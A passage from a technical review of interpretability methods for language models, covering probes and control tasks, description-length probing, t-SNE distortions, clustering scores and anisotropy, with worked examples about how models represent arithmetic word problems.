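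The 20 problems about the start of the story are the most informative, because a probe that detects the operation gets them right and one that relies on the verb's meaning gets them all wrong. A researcher could also write equal numbers of both kinds of question for each verb, so that the verb doesn't predict the operation.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, show that a probe's accuracy can fall sharply on verbs left out of its training. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John does. They trained linear probes to identify who does the action, then tested them either on one sentence left out of training or on all the sentences with a left-out verb. For sentences of the "promised" type, the best probes on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, scored 92% on left-out sentences but 50% and 25%, respectively, on left-out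 verbs. The 25% score suggests that the Llama probe treated unfamiliar verbs as if they worked like "told".

In the larger Qwen3-14B, the scores were 99% and 97%, and both stayed above 90% from layer 12 to layer 25 of 40. With only 24 sentences of this type, each one counts for about four percentage points, but the drops in the small models are far larger.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks mentioned in the previous section. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cards" might be a preposition in every sentence. A language model can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

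selectivity = accuracy on the real labels - accuracy on the control labels.

They tested ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers above its input vectors. On layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe was hardly any better at predicting the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

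Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%) than on layer 2 (96.6%), but it was more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which helps the probe there. A probe for the operation in a word problem could likewise be most accurate at a low layer because the word "eats" is easiest to recognise there.

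Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task is fairly trivial and rewards pure memorisation, because it gives a word like "love" only one tag, while in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone, since the hidden states also help to identify the word. Its own probe, which uses a trained prompt, scored 74.5% on random tags and was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

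Even high selectivity wouldn't establish that a layer encodes problem structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But with hundreds of verbs, a probe could predict the operation by detecting whether something is lost and still do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

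A control works better if it targets the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written solution will help a model when patched into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could predict success from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The study scores the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

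For word problems, the equivalent would be to shuffle the operation labels among problems with the same verb. In the invented dataset, a probe that detected only the verb would then score about 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

### Counting the effort in bits

Two layers can give the same accuracy even if the probe needs far more examples to learn from one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a score that also reflects this difference. In their setup, Alice has the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes -log2 p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.07 bits at 0.95.

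In one version, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both retrain the probe after each block. The total length of the message is

L = t1 log2 K - [log2 p1(block 2) + log2 p2(block 3) + ...],

where t1 is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The term p1(block 2) is the probability that a probe trained on block 1 gives to the correct labels of block 2. The next term uses a probe trained on blocks 1 and 2, and so on.

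Suppose 100 problems, each labeled with one of two operations, are split into blocks of 10, 30 and 60. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 10 bits. At layer A, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, so those blocks take 9.7 and 4.4 bits, for a total of about 24. At layer B, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95, and the total is about 40. The final probes are equally good, but the one at layer A learned from fewer examples.

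Voita and Titov applied this to the tags Hewitt and Liang had used, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

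At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags still took many more bits. The real tags took the fewest bits at layer 1, while the gap between real and random tags was largest at layer 2. The best layer therefore depends on whether the researcher wants the labels to be easiest to learn or wants success to depend least on recognising words.

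Researchers still use description-length probes, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But cue words can also produce a short description length. If the word "eats" predicts the operation, a probe will learn the labels quickly, which shortens the description.

### Whether a layer can add information

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic objection. A frozen model computes its hidden states from the text alone, so they can't contain more information about the equation than the text does. Let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits that one reveals about the other on average. Then

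I(equation; layer k + 1) ≤ I(equation; layer k) ≤ I(equation; text).

A powerful enough probe, given enough data, could therefore recover from the bottom of the model anything it can recover from the top. If accuracy rises with depth, the amount of information can't be the reason. (The inequality applies to all the token vectors of a layer together. A single vector can gain information, as BERT's CLS vector does after layer 0.)

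The usual reply is that probes measure how easy the information is to extract. For example, in the invented dataset, let v be 1 if the verb describes a gain and -1 if it describes a loss, and let q be 1 if the question is about the end of the story and -1 if it is about the start. The problem needs addition if v × q is 1 and subtraction if it is -1.

If a layer's vectors were (v, q), they would determine the operation completely, but a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right. If the next layer's vectors were (v, q, v × q), a linear probe could get all four right from the last number. The next layer adds no information about the operation, but it carries out a step towards solving the problem. The improvement is easy to miss in an unbalanced dataset. With the 200 problems in the table, the best linear probe's accuracy would rise from 95% to 100%, because the combination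 it gets wrong at the first layer is rare. With equal numbers of each combination, it would rise from 75% to 100%.

Voita and Titov make a similar point formally. Mutual information limits how far a probe can compress the labels, but the length of the compressed message also depends on how simple the rule is. If this reply is right, "layer k encodes the equation" means that one kind of probe can easily extract the equation from layer k, and another kind may extract it more easily from a different layer.

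### Dependencies in generated problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided most cue words by generating their problems with a program. The program chose at random which quantities depended on which, then wrote a sentence for each dependency and shuffled the sentences. One sentence sets the number of school daypacks in each film studio to 12 more than the sum of two other quantities. Because the links are random, a model cannot infer them from the words "film studio". The researchers trained small decoders like GPT-2 from scratch on these problems and tested them on solution templates that had not appeared in training.

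They then probed whether one quantity depended on another, directly or through a chain of other quantities, and whether a quantity was needed for the answer. To test a quantity, they added its name after the problem and probed the hidden state at the end of the name. The probe was linear, apart from a small trainable adjustment to the input embeddings, and the rest of the model was frozen.

At the last layer, probes detected dependencies between quantities with about 99% accuracy before the model had seen the question, even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. Probes for whether a quantity was needed were 99.8% accurate on problems with 15 operations, the most in that training set, and 94.7% accurate on problems with 23. Probes on the trained model did much better than probes on a model with random weights.

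The best layer depended on the length of the chain. In a 20-layer model, probes on lower layers were good at identifying needed quantities close to the one in the question. Probes on deeper layers were more accurate and could also identify quantities several links away. This is some of the best probing evidence that problem structure is easier to decode in deeper layers. It agrees with Slobodkin and colleagues' finding in BERT that relations over longer distances appear at higher layers.

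But these models had seen only generated word problems, so the result may not apply to models with general pretraining. The method also doesn't show when the model works out a dependency. The model might already have it in its hidden states, or might compute it while processing the added name, which passes through every layer. The comparison with random weights doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

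### Trees and steps in written solutions

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for structure in general-purpose models. They asked the models for the shortest path between nodes of a small tree and recorded the hidden states of the nodes in the answer. After reducing each hidden state to 10 numbers, they trained a linear map B so that

|Bx - By| ≈ the number of edges between the two nodes,

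where x and y are the reduced vectors of the nodes. Another linear probe predicted each node's depth, its distance from the root. In a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, both probes did best in the middle-to-late layers, roughly 25 to 35.

They then used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each written solution, a language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on, and the researchers averaged each step's token vectors. The table shows the best correlations across all layers between predicted and actual values.

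| Model with 14 billion weights | Distance between steps | Depth of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Chat model | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The distance probes accounted for only 7% to 8% of the variance and the depth probes for about a quarter. Both outperformed shuffled baselines over a broad range of layers. Dawes and colleagues describe the signal as weaker than in the tree task. This isn't clear for depth, because the best correlations over all test trees were only 0.37 and 0.34 for the same two models.

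A probe could also predict depth fairly well by detecting only a step's position, because steps that depend on many earlier ones tend to come late in the solution. The chat model's results fit this explanation. Its solutions were shorter than the reasoning model's, and each step more often depended on the one just before it, which ties depth more closely to position. Its depth correlation was slightly higher than the reasoning model's, while its distance correlation was slightly lower.

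Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested for such shortcuts directly. They divided models' written solutions into passages, and GPT-5 labelled each passage with one of eight reasoning operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. On a sample of 84 passages, its labels matched the human majority 76% of the time. The researchers then compared classifiers that used only a passage's position, only its words, or its averaged hidden states. These are the AUROC scores for two of the three models:

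| Model | Position | Words | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Across the three models, classifiers using hidden states scored 0.041 to 0.097 higher than the best word-based classifier. For the two models in the table, the word-based classifier achieved 80% and 76% of the hidden-state classifier's improvement over guessing, so wording explains much of the signal.

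The remainder may not be structure, because the word-based classifiers ignored word order and everything before the passage, while the hidden states can contain information about both. But isolated cue words can't explain it all. The probe for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.919 on passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation. Even common words such as "so" and "the" had different hidden states depending on the operation around them, most clearly in the middle-to-late layers.

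When Jeong and colleagues used a single token from the middle of each passage, the middle layers gave the best results. In one of their comparisons, results for six of the eight operations peaked between layers 16 and 22. Averaging the token vectors often gave strong results from earlier layers, so which layers do best again depends on the pooling method.

These labels describe the kind of step a model is writing. "10 - 3 = 7" and "10 + 3 = 13" are both arithmetic, so a perfect score would not show that the model represents the difference between subtraction and addition. The probes also did almost as well on steps with factual errors as on other steps from the same incorrect solutions (0.955 and 0.971).

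### What a good score predicts

If probes find the structure that models use, models with better probe scores should do better on tasks that need that structure. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal and colleagues tested this for syntax in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words, then compared the models' probe scores with their scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

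A score 10 points higher on one standard probe went with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and this could easily be chance (p = 0.117). Scores on another probe had no relation to BLiMP scores. The p-value for the first probe implies a 95% interval from about -0.4 to 3.0 points, so the study doesn't exclude a moderate relation.

The results for individual sentences are more damaging. The researchers checked whether the probe found the link that decides a pair, such as the one between a verb and its subject. The probe and the model agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, in only 40% to 60% of cases. If each were independently right 70% of the time, they would agree in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

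Lu and colleagues compared probes with models' answers on their sentences about telling and promising. ("Decoded" in their title refers to the model's output, not to what a probe can read.) When asked who leaves in the "promised" sentences, the small instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B gave the right person the higher probability in 25% of cases, while a probe reached 90% accuracy. But that probe's accuracy fell to 47% on held-out verbs, so it is doubtful that the model encoded the relation in a general form.

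The probe on Qwen3-14B did generalise to new verbs, reaching 100% on the "promised" sentences, while the model chose the right paraphrase for only 58% of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that a large gap remains even at this size. But when they presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, the model got 94% right with one prompt and 96% with another. Most of the larger model's gap therefore seems to depend on how they posed the question.

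The generated word problems connect probes more closely to behaviour. Ye and colleagues replaced the questions in some problems, which sometimes led the model to compute quantities it didn't need. In their harder dataset, the probe correctly classified 90% to 92% of all quantities in these problems, but only 17% to 24% of the unneeded quantities that the model went on to compute. The probe had usually classified these as needed before the model wrote the first step of its solution.

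A connection like this could still have a common cause, so Dawes and colleagues also removed the directions their distance probe had found and reran the models on GSM8K. The reasoning model lost 5.5% of its previously correct answers, compared with 2.7% when they removed the same number of random directions, a difference of about 10 problems. The chat model lost 34%, compared with 6% with random directions removed.

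## Pictures and clusters of representations

A probe can learn a task by itself, which makes its score hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at which hidden states lie close together, either in a picture or with a clustering program, instead of training a classifier. Most of the pictures, including Li and colleagues' plots of word problems, are made with t-SNE, which distorts the data. Some of these distortions matter especially when comparing layers.

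### How t-SNE draws a map

The method, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, starts by turning distances into probabilities. Suppose that each point picks one other point as its neighbour and usually picks a close one. Point i picks point j with probability

p(j|i) = exp(-d(i, j)²/2σi²) / [the sum of exp(-d(i, k)²/2σi²) over all other points k],

where d is the distance between two vectors, and σi sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If σi is 1 and there are three other points at distances 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

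The user sets σi indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of a point's probabilities in bits. In the example H is 0.79, so the perplexity is about 1.7. The program adjusts σi separately for each point until that point's perplexity matches the chosen value, usually between 5 and 50. Points in denser regions get a smaller σi. The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points to get one probability p(i, j) for each pair.

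Next, the program scatters the points on a plane and calculates a second set of probabilities from their distances there. If m(i, j) is the distance between two points on the map,

q(i, j) = [1/(1 + m(i, j)²)] / [the sum of the same expression over all pairs].

This expression falls more slowly with distance than the exponential does, so points that were moderately far apart can move much further apart on the map. They need the extra room because a plane can't always preserve the distances between points in a higher-dimensional space. For example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane.

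Finally, the program moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities as similar as possible. It minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

C = the sum over all pairs of p(i, j) × log[p(i, j)/q(i, j)].

If two close neighbours with p = 0.1 end up far apart on the map, with q = 0.01, they add 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 to C. If two distant points with p = 0.01 end up close together, with q = 0.1, their own term is only -0.02, and the penalty comes from having less probability left for the other pairs. The method therefore penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points close together.

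### What the map does not preserve

Because σi adapts to the density around each point, the map tends to even out the sizes of clusters. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows two clusters that look about the same size on the map, although one is ten times as spread out as the other in the original data. A tight group of subtraction problems on a map is therefore not evidence that their vectors are unusually similar.

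Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. The map can also show clusters that don't exist in the data. In one example, 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions formed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2.

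Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the original space. But Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) argue in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* that real data often violate the assumptions of such proofs, and they give examples where t-SNE hid strong clusters and tuning didn't help.

The opposite inference, from a clear picture to clear clusters, is even weaker. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the same map can come from strongly clustered data or from data with almost no separation between the clusters. This is because adding a constant c to every squared distance in the first formula multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(-c/2σi²), which cancels out.

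For example, suppose problems with the same equation are 1 apart and problems with different equations are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. Problems with different equations were three times as far apart as problems with the same equation and are now only 4% further apart, but the map is the same. This would happen if every problem's vector gained a large component in a direction of its own, for instance because the layer added details unique to that problem.

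Because the program chooses new values of σi for every layer, two layers can produce equally clear pictures even if problems with the same equation are much closer together in one of them. This adjustment can help someone who only wants to know whether groups exist, because it filters out some kinds of noise.

t-SNE maps also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE map can show one point extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. They also tested sentence vectors that the encoder RoBERTa produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters on the map intact, while adding 220 points designed to be near neighbours of all the others halved the map's clustering score. The outlying problems that Li and colleagues' model tended to get wrong could therefore look like ordinary members of their group on a t-SNE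 plot.

### Checking a picture

The simplest check is to redraw the map with different perplexities and random starting positions. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted a knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and the other three gave different broken shapes. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same shape. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) recommends publishing additional maps and reporting the share of nearest neighbours that the map preserves. If 6 of a problem's 10 nearest neighbours in the original space are still among its 10 nearest on the map, the share for that problem is 60%.

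A second check is to shuffle the labels. A researcher could measure how well the problems group by equation, then reassign the equations at random and measure again, perhaps 200 times. If b of the 200 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/201. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation. To also rule out cue words, the researcher would have to shuffle only among problems that share a cue, as with probes.

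The score should come from the original vectors, because a score computed on the map includes all of the map's distortions. Three measures are common. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b - a)/max(a, b).

The silhouette score, the average of s over all points, lies between -1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups are barely separated. Suppose that a layer placed two subtraction problems at 0 and 2 on a line and two multiplication problems at 10 and 12. For the problem at 0, the distance to the other subtraction problem (a) is 2 and the average distance to the multiplication problems (b) is 11, so s is (11 - 2)/11 = 0.82. The average over the four problems is 0.80. In the earlier example, adding 100 to the squared distances would lower the silhouette score from 0.67 to 0.04 without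 changing the map.

The formula for the Calinski-Harabasz index, which Li and colleagues used, is

CH = [B/(k - 1)] / [W/(n - k)].

Here n is the number of points and k the number of groups. W is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its group's centre, and B is the sum of the squared distances from each group's centre to the overall centre, counted once for every point in the group. On the line, the group centres are at 1 and 11 and the overall centre is at 6, so B is 100, W is 4 and the index is 50. The index has no upper limit and grows with the size of the sample. Including each problem twice would raise it to 150, although the groups would be no better separated. B/(B + W), the share of the variance that lies between groups, avoids this problem and is 96% in both cases.

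Normalised mutual information (NMI) starts from groups that a program has found without seeing the labels, and measures how much they reveal about the labels. One common version is

NMI = 2 × I(groups; labels) / [H(groups) + H(labels)],

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. If a program divided the four problems about cards and mowing by operation, the NMI with the operation would be 1. If it divided them by story, each group would contain one subtraction and one multiplication, and the NMI would be 0. The values in between are lower than one might expect. For two equally large groups that each consist of 85% one operation and 15% the other, NMI is only 0.39. At 75% and 25%, it is 0.19.

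A layer can score low on any of these measures and still contain the information, as in the toy example with cards and mowing.

### Phrase types and word groups in BERT

Jawahar and colleagues used t-SNE plots and normalized mutual information (NMI) to test whether BERT groups phrases by type, such as noun phrases ("the cards") and verb phrases ("to demonstrate"). They took 3,000 phrases and 500 other stretches of text. They represented each one with 3,072 numbers by joining the hidden states of its first and last tokens, the element-by-element product of those two states, and their difference. In the t-SNE plots, phrases of the same type lay close together in layers 1 and 2, but much less so in layers 11 and 12. They then sorted the representations at each layer into ten groups using k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around centres.

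| Lower layers | NMI | Upper layers | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 7 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 11 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.19 |

Nearly all of the decline happens by layer 6. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that the lower layers capture information about phrases and the upper layers dilute it.

Phrase type is a grammatical property, so this result fits badly with the idea that syntax belongs to the middle layers. In the same paper, a probe for the sequence of main phrases in a sentence did best at layer 7. One likely explanation is that the groups in layer 1 partly reflect wording. Many noun phrases begin with "the" or "a", and a phrase that begins with "to" and a verb is easy to classify from its first and last words alone. A value for layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, would have tested this, but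 the published figures begin at layer 1.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the hidden states at every layer of a frozen BERT-base, then looked for names for the clusters. They used about 210,000 tokens from news sentences, leaving out function words such as "the". The program started with each token in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose union least increased the spread within clusters, until 1,000 remained. The researchers chose this number by trial because the silhouette score proved unreliable.

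Human annotators looked at 279 of the clusters in the last layer and judged 87% of them meaningful. Some were surprisingly specific, such as one for decimal numbers in percentages and another for those in sums of money. To compare layers, Dalvi and colleagues instead used labels from existing resources, and counted a cluster as matching a label if at least 90% of its tokens had that label.

Clusters of words that share a string of letters were most common at layer 0 and declined steadily. Clusters based on suffixes such as "-ful" peaked in the lower-middle layers, perhaps because suffixes often carry grammatical information. Parts of speech and other syntactic labels appeared mostly in the middle and higher layers. Groups of words with related meanings, taken from the dictionary database WordNet, were most common in the bottom layers and declined after the middle layers.

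So word form and word meaning both become less prominent with depth, while grammar becomes more prominent, which supports the usual summary that lower layers encode lexical content. But two surface properties also became more prominent with depth. Clusters based on capital letters became more common, and clusters of words that come first in their sentence appeared mainly in the last layers. Capital letters mark names, which may be why the upper layers separate capitalised words from others.

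The method affects these trends. Dalvi and colleagues scaled each curve to its own maximum, so a steep curve can represent very few clusters. At layer 12, for example, 297 clusters matched a part of speech but only 5 matched a suffix. The researchers also produced the grammatical labels with classifiers built on BERT, which may favour groupings that BERT's upper layers already make. Clusters in the last layer still reflected meaning, although they matched WordNet's categories less often. Of the 174 labels that annotators gave them, 152 were semantic, such as towns in Germany or football players.

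Dalvi and colleagues found phrase types in the middle and higher layers, whereas Jawahar and colleagues found them at the bottom. Jawahar and colleagues clustered vectors that included the first word of each phrase, often a function word, while Dalvi and colleagues removed function words and clustered single tokens. Jawahar and colleagues also used only 10 groups, which capture much broader differences than Dalvi and colleagues' 1,000.

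*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) represents BERT's hidden states as a graph instead of a flat t-SNE map. It sorts the states by vector length into overlapping bands, clusters each band using all 768 dimensions, and links clusters that share a token. In layer 3, a chain of adjectives split into words for size and words for quality. In layer 9, "in" as used for times separated from "in" as used for places, and in layer 12 "me" separated from "my". These examples suggest that the upper layers distinguish word uses more finely. However, the researchers selected the examples from many graphs, and they warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want.

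### Fifteen formats for the same circuits

None of the clusters in BERT concern problem structure. Two studies from 2026 come closer and seem to reach opposite conclusions. The first is the logic-circuit study mentioned earlier. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that notation dominates a model's hidden states. Their position paper argues that better notations could make language models more capable, and supports this with an experiment on one model and one type of problem.

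The experiment used 100 generated logic circuits with 5 or 6 inputs and 12 to 16 gates. Each question asked how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. Each circuit appeared in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean expressions and a matrix of connections. The token vectors for each version were averaged in Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer decoder. A t-SNE plot of the last layer showed 15 tight, separate clusters, one for each format. Scores computed from the original vectors agree with the plot.

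| Layer | Silhouette score by format | Variance between formats | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| 32 | 0.943 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 64 | 0.931 | 96.8% | 3.2% |

At layers 16 and 48, both measures were at least 0.82. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the formats in separate regions from the first layer to the last. They attribute the remaining variance to logical content.

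The layer 0 result suggests a more mundane explanation. At that layer, an average vector reflects only which tokens a text contains and how often. The formats use different symbols and keywords, and the sample prompts open by naming their format. The circuits are all of similar size and use the same labels for inputs and gates, so their averages within any one format have to be close. The connections between gates determine the answer but hardly affect token counts. A set of circuits ranging from 3 to 300 gates would have given a lower share for format in the same model.

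All 15 formats formed separate clusters, but Qwen3-32B could still solve the circuits in some of them. It answered 100% of the questions correctly with Boolean expressions and 92.5% with a netlist, a list of components and their connections, but only about 14% with a notation called Petri nets. The separation therefore can't explain why some formats worked so much better than others.

A more sensitive test would subtract each format's average vector from the vector of every circuit written in that format, much as Acevedo and colleagues subtracted syntax from sentence vectors. If the netlist version of a circuit then lay closest to the Boolean version of the same circuit, the layer would contain a representation of the circuit that the two formats share.

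### Clusters of solutions

The second study, *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026), looked at how models solve problems instead of how they represent the question. Eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights wrote solutions to 3,800 problems from five collections. The researchers then passed each model's solutions back through it and took three measurements from every module they recorded. Two describe the average size of the module's activations. The third multiplies that size by a gradient, which measures how strongly small changes to the module's weights would affect the probability of the solution.

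A solution's signature consists of the measurements from all modules. Goudarzi and colleagues compressed each signature to 20 numbers and ran k-means separately for each model and collection, which gave 225 clusters. In 36.9% of these clusters, more than 70% of the problems came from one topic, such as algebra or geometry. When they clustered the words of the same solutions, this was true of 81.8% of the clusters.

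The 36.9% figure overstates the role of topic because the GSM8K collection has only one topic label, so all 43 of its clusters automatically count as having a dominant topic. Without GSM8K, the figure is 22.0%. In the two collections of competition problems, only 1 of 86 clusters had a dominant topic.

To find out what the solutions in each cluster had in common, the researchers gave two language models the five solutions nearest to the cluster's centre and asked them to name a specific approach that at least four of the five shared. The models succeeded for 82% and 77% of the clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of control sets drawn at random from other clusters in the same collection. One cluster contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, and all five solutions turned the conditions into equations and eliminated variables.

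The ratings don't show that signatures reveal more about approach than words do, because the judges didn't rate the text-based clusters. Five solutions with very similar wording might also share an approach. The silhouette scores are weak evidence of real clusters. Every clustering scored better than 200 random groupings with the same group sizes, but k-means forms compact groups and would beat random groupings even on data without clusters. A fairer comparison would run k-means on artificial data of that kind. The average silhouette score was only 0.20, so the clusters overlap far more than the 15 formats do.

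Goudarzi and colleagues also asked the models to solve 50 problems in different ways. The solutions fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems that had several approach prompts, depending on the model. When the researchers only reworded the problem, 70% to 84% of the solutions stayed in the original cluster for seven of the models, and 48% did for Mistral-7B.

These results are closer than they look, because the first is a percentage of problems and the second is a percentage of individual prompts. For the smallest Qwen model, 72% of reworded prompts kept their cluster. If the two rewordings of each problem changed cluster independently, at least one would change in 1 - 0.72² = 48% of problems, compared with 64% for the different approaches. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives 33% for rewordings, compared with 94% for different approaches, which is much stronger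 evidence that the signature depends on the approach.

### Why the two results are compatible

Yang and colleagues used 15 formats, but all their problems required tracing signals through a circuit. Goudarzi and colleagues included many solution approaches, but they clustered each collection separately, so differences in format between collections couldn't affect the clusters. Given this choice of problems, we would expect format to have a larger effect in the first study and solution approach to have a larger effect in the second, even if both had used the same model.

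An averaged hidden state preserves the direction of the token vectors, which depends heavily on the tokens. A signature reduces each module to three numbers and discards direction. It records how active each module was, but not which words or quantities the activity represented. Two solutions could therefore have similar signatures and very different hidden states.

The two studies also analyzed different texts. Yang and colleagues compared representations of a problem as the model reads it, while Goudarzi and colleagues compared signatures of the solution it writes. A model might represent two notations very differently while reading and still carry out similar steps when it answers. The solution also states those steps, so a signature computed over its tokens can reflect the approach even if the model didn't represent that approach while reading the problem.

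Only Yang and colleagues' result is tied to particular layers, and they found format at every depth they sampled. Goudarzi and colleagues' signatures can't be traced to a single layer because they combine measurements from the whole network before clustering. Repeating the clustering layer by layer would help, but the gradient for a module in layer 5, for example, depends on all the layers between it and the output, so a cluster found there could reflect processing in much later layers. Clustering only the two measurements of activation size at each layer would avoid this problem and show where differences in approach first appear.

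## What distances between representations leave out

Measuring distances between the original vectors avoids the distortions of t-SNE, but even exact distances can mislead researchers about what a layer encodes. Several causes of this problem grow stronger or weaker with depth, so their effects can look like a shift from surface meaning to problem structure.

### Similarity that all texts share

The hidden states of a layer often point in similar directions, a tendency called anisotropy. A cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated texts are at that layer.

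*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT was much more anisotropic in its second-to-last layer than in its last. If random words have an average similarity of 0.99, two uses of one word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore calculated a separate baseline for each layer and subtracted it from that layer's similarity scores.

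The numbers below are invented.

| | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Random pairs | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Excess | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The matched pairs seem to become more alike with depth, but in the upper layer they are hardly more alike than random pairs.

Subtraction can also exaggerate a decline. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a baseline of 0.85 leaves room for an excess of only 0.15. Suppose the whole baseline comes from one constant vector added to every text's vector, and the remaining parts all have the same length and are at right angles to the constant. Without the constant, the similarity of the matched pairs would be (s - b)/(1 - b), where s is their measured similarity and b is that of the random pairs. This gives 0.43 for the lower layer and 0.33 for the upper one, a much smaller drop than subtraction gives.

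In Li and colleagues' word problems, the same-equation curve rose with depth and the same-story curve fell. A rising baseline could explain the rise but not the fall, and it could even make the fall look smaller than it was. For example, if the baseline rose from 0.55 to 0.70 while the same-story curve dropped from 0.90 to 0.80, that curve's excess over the baseline would shrink from 0.35 to 0.10.

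### Dimensions that dominate the cosine

Anisotropy doesn't have to involve the whole vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, wrote the cosine of two vectors u and v as a sum with one term for each dimension:

cos(u, v) = u1v1/(|u||v|) + u2v2/(|u||v|) + ... + u768v768/(|u||v|).

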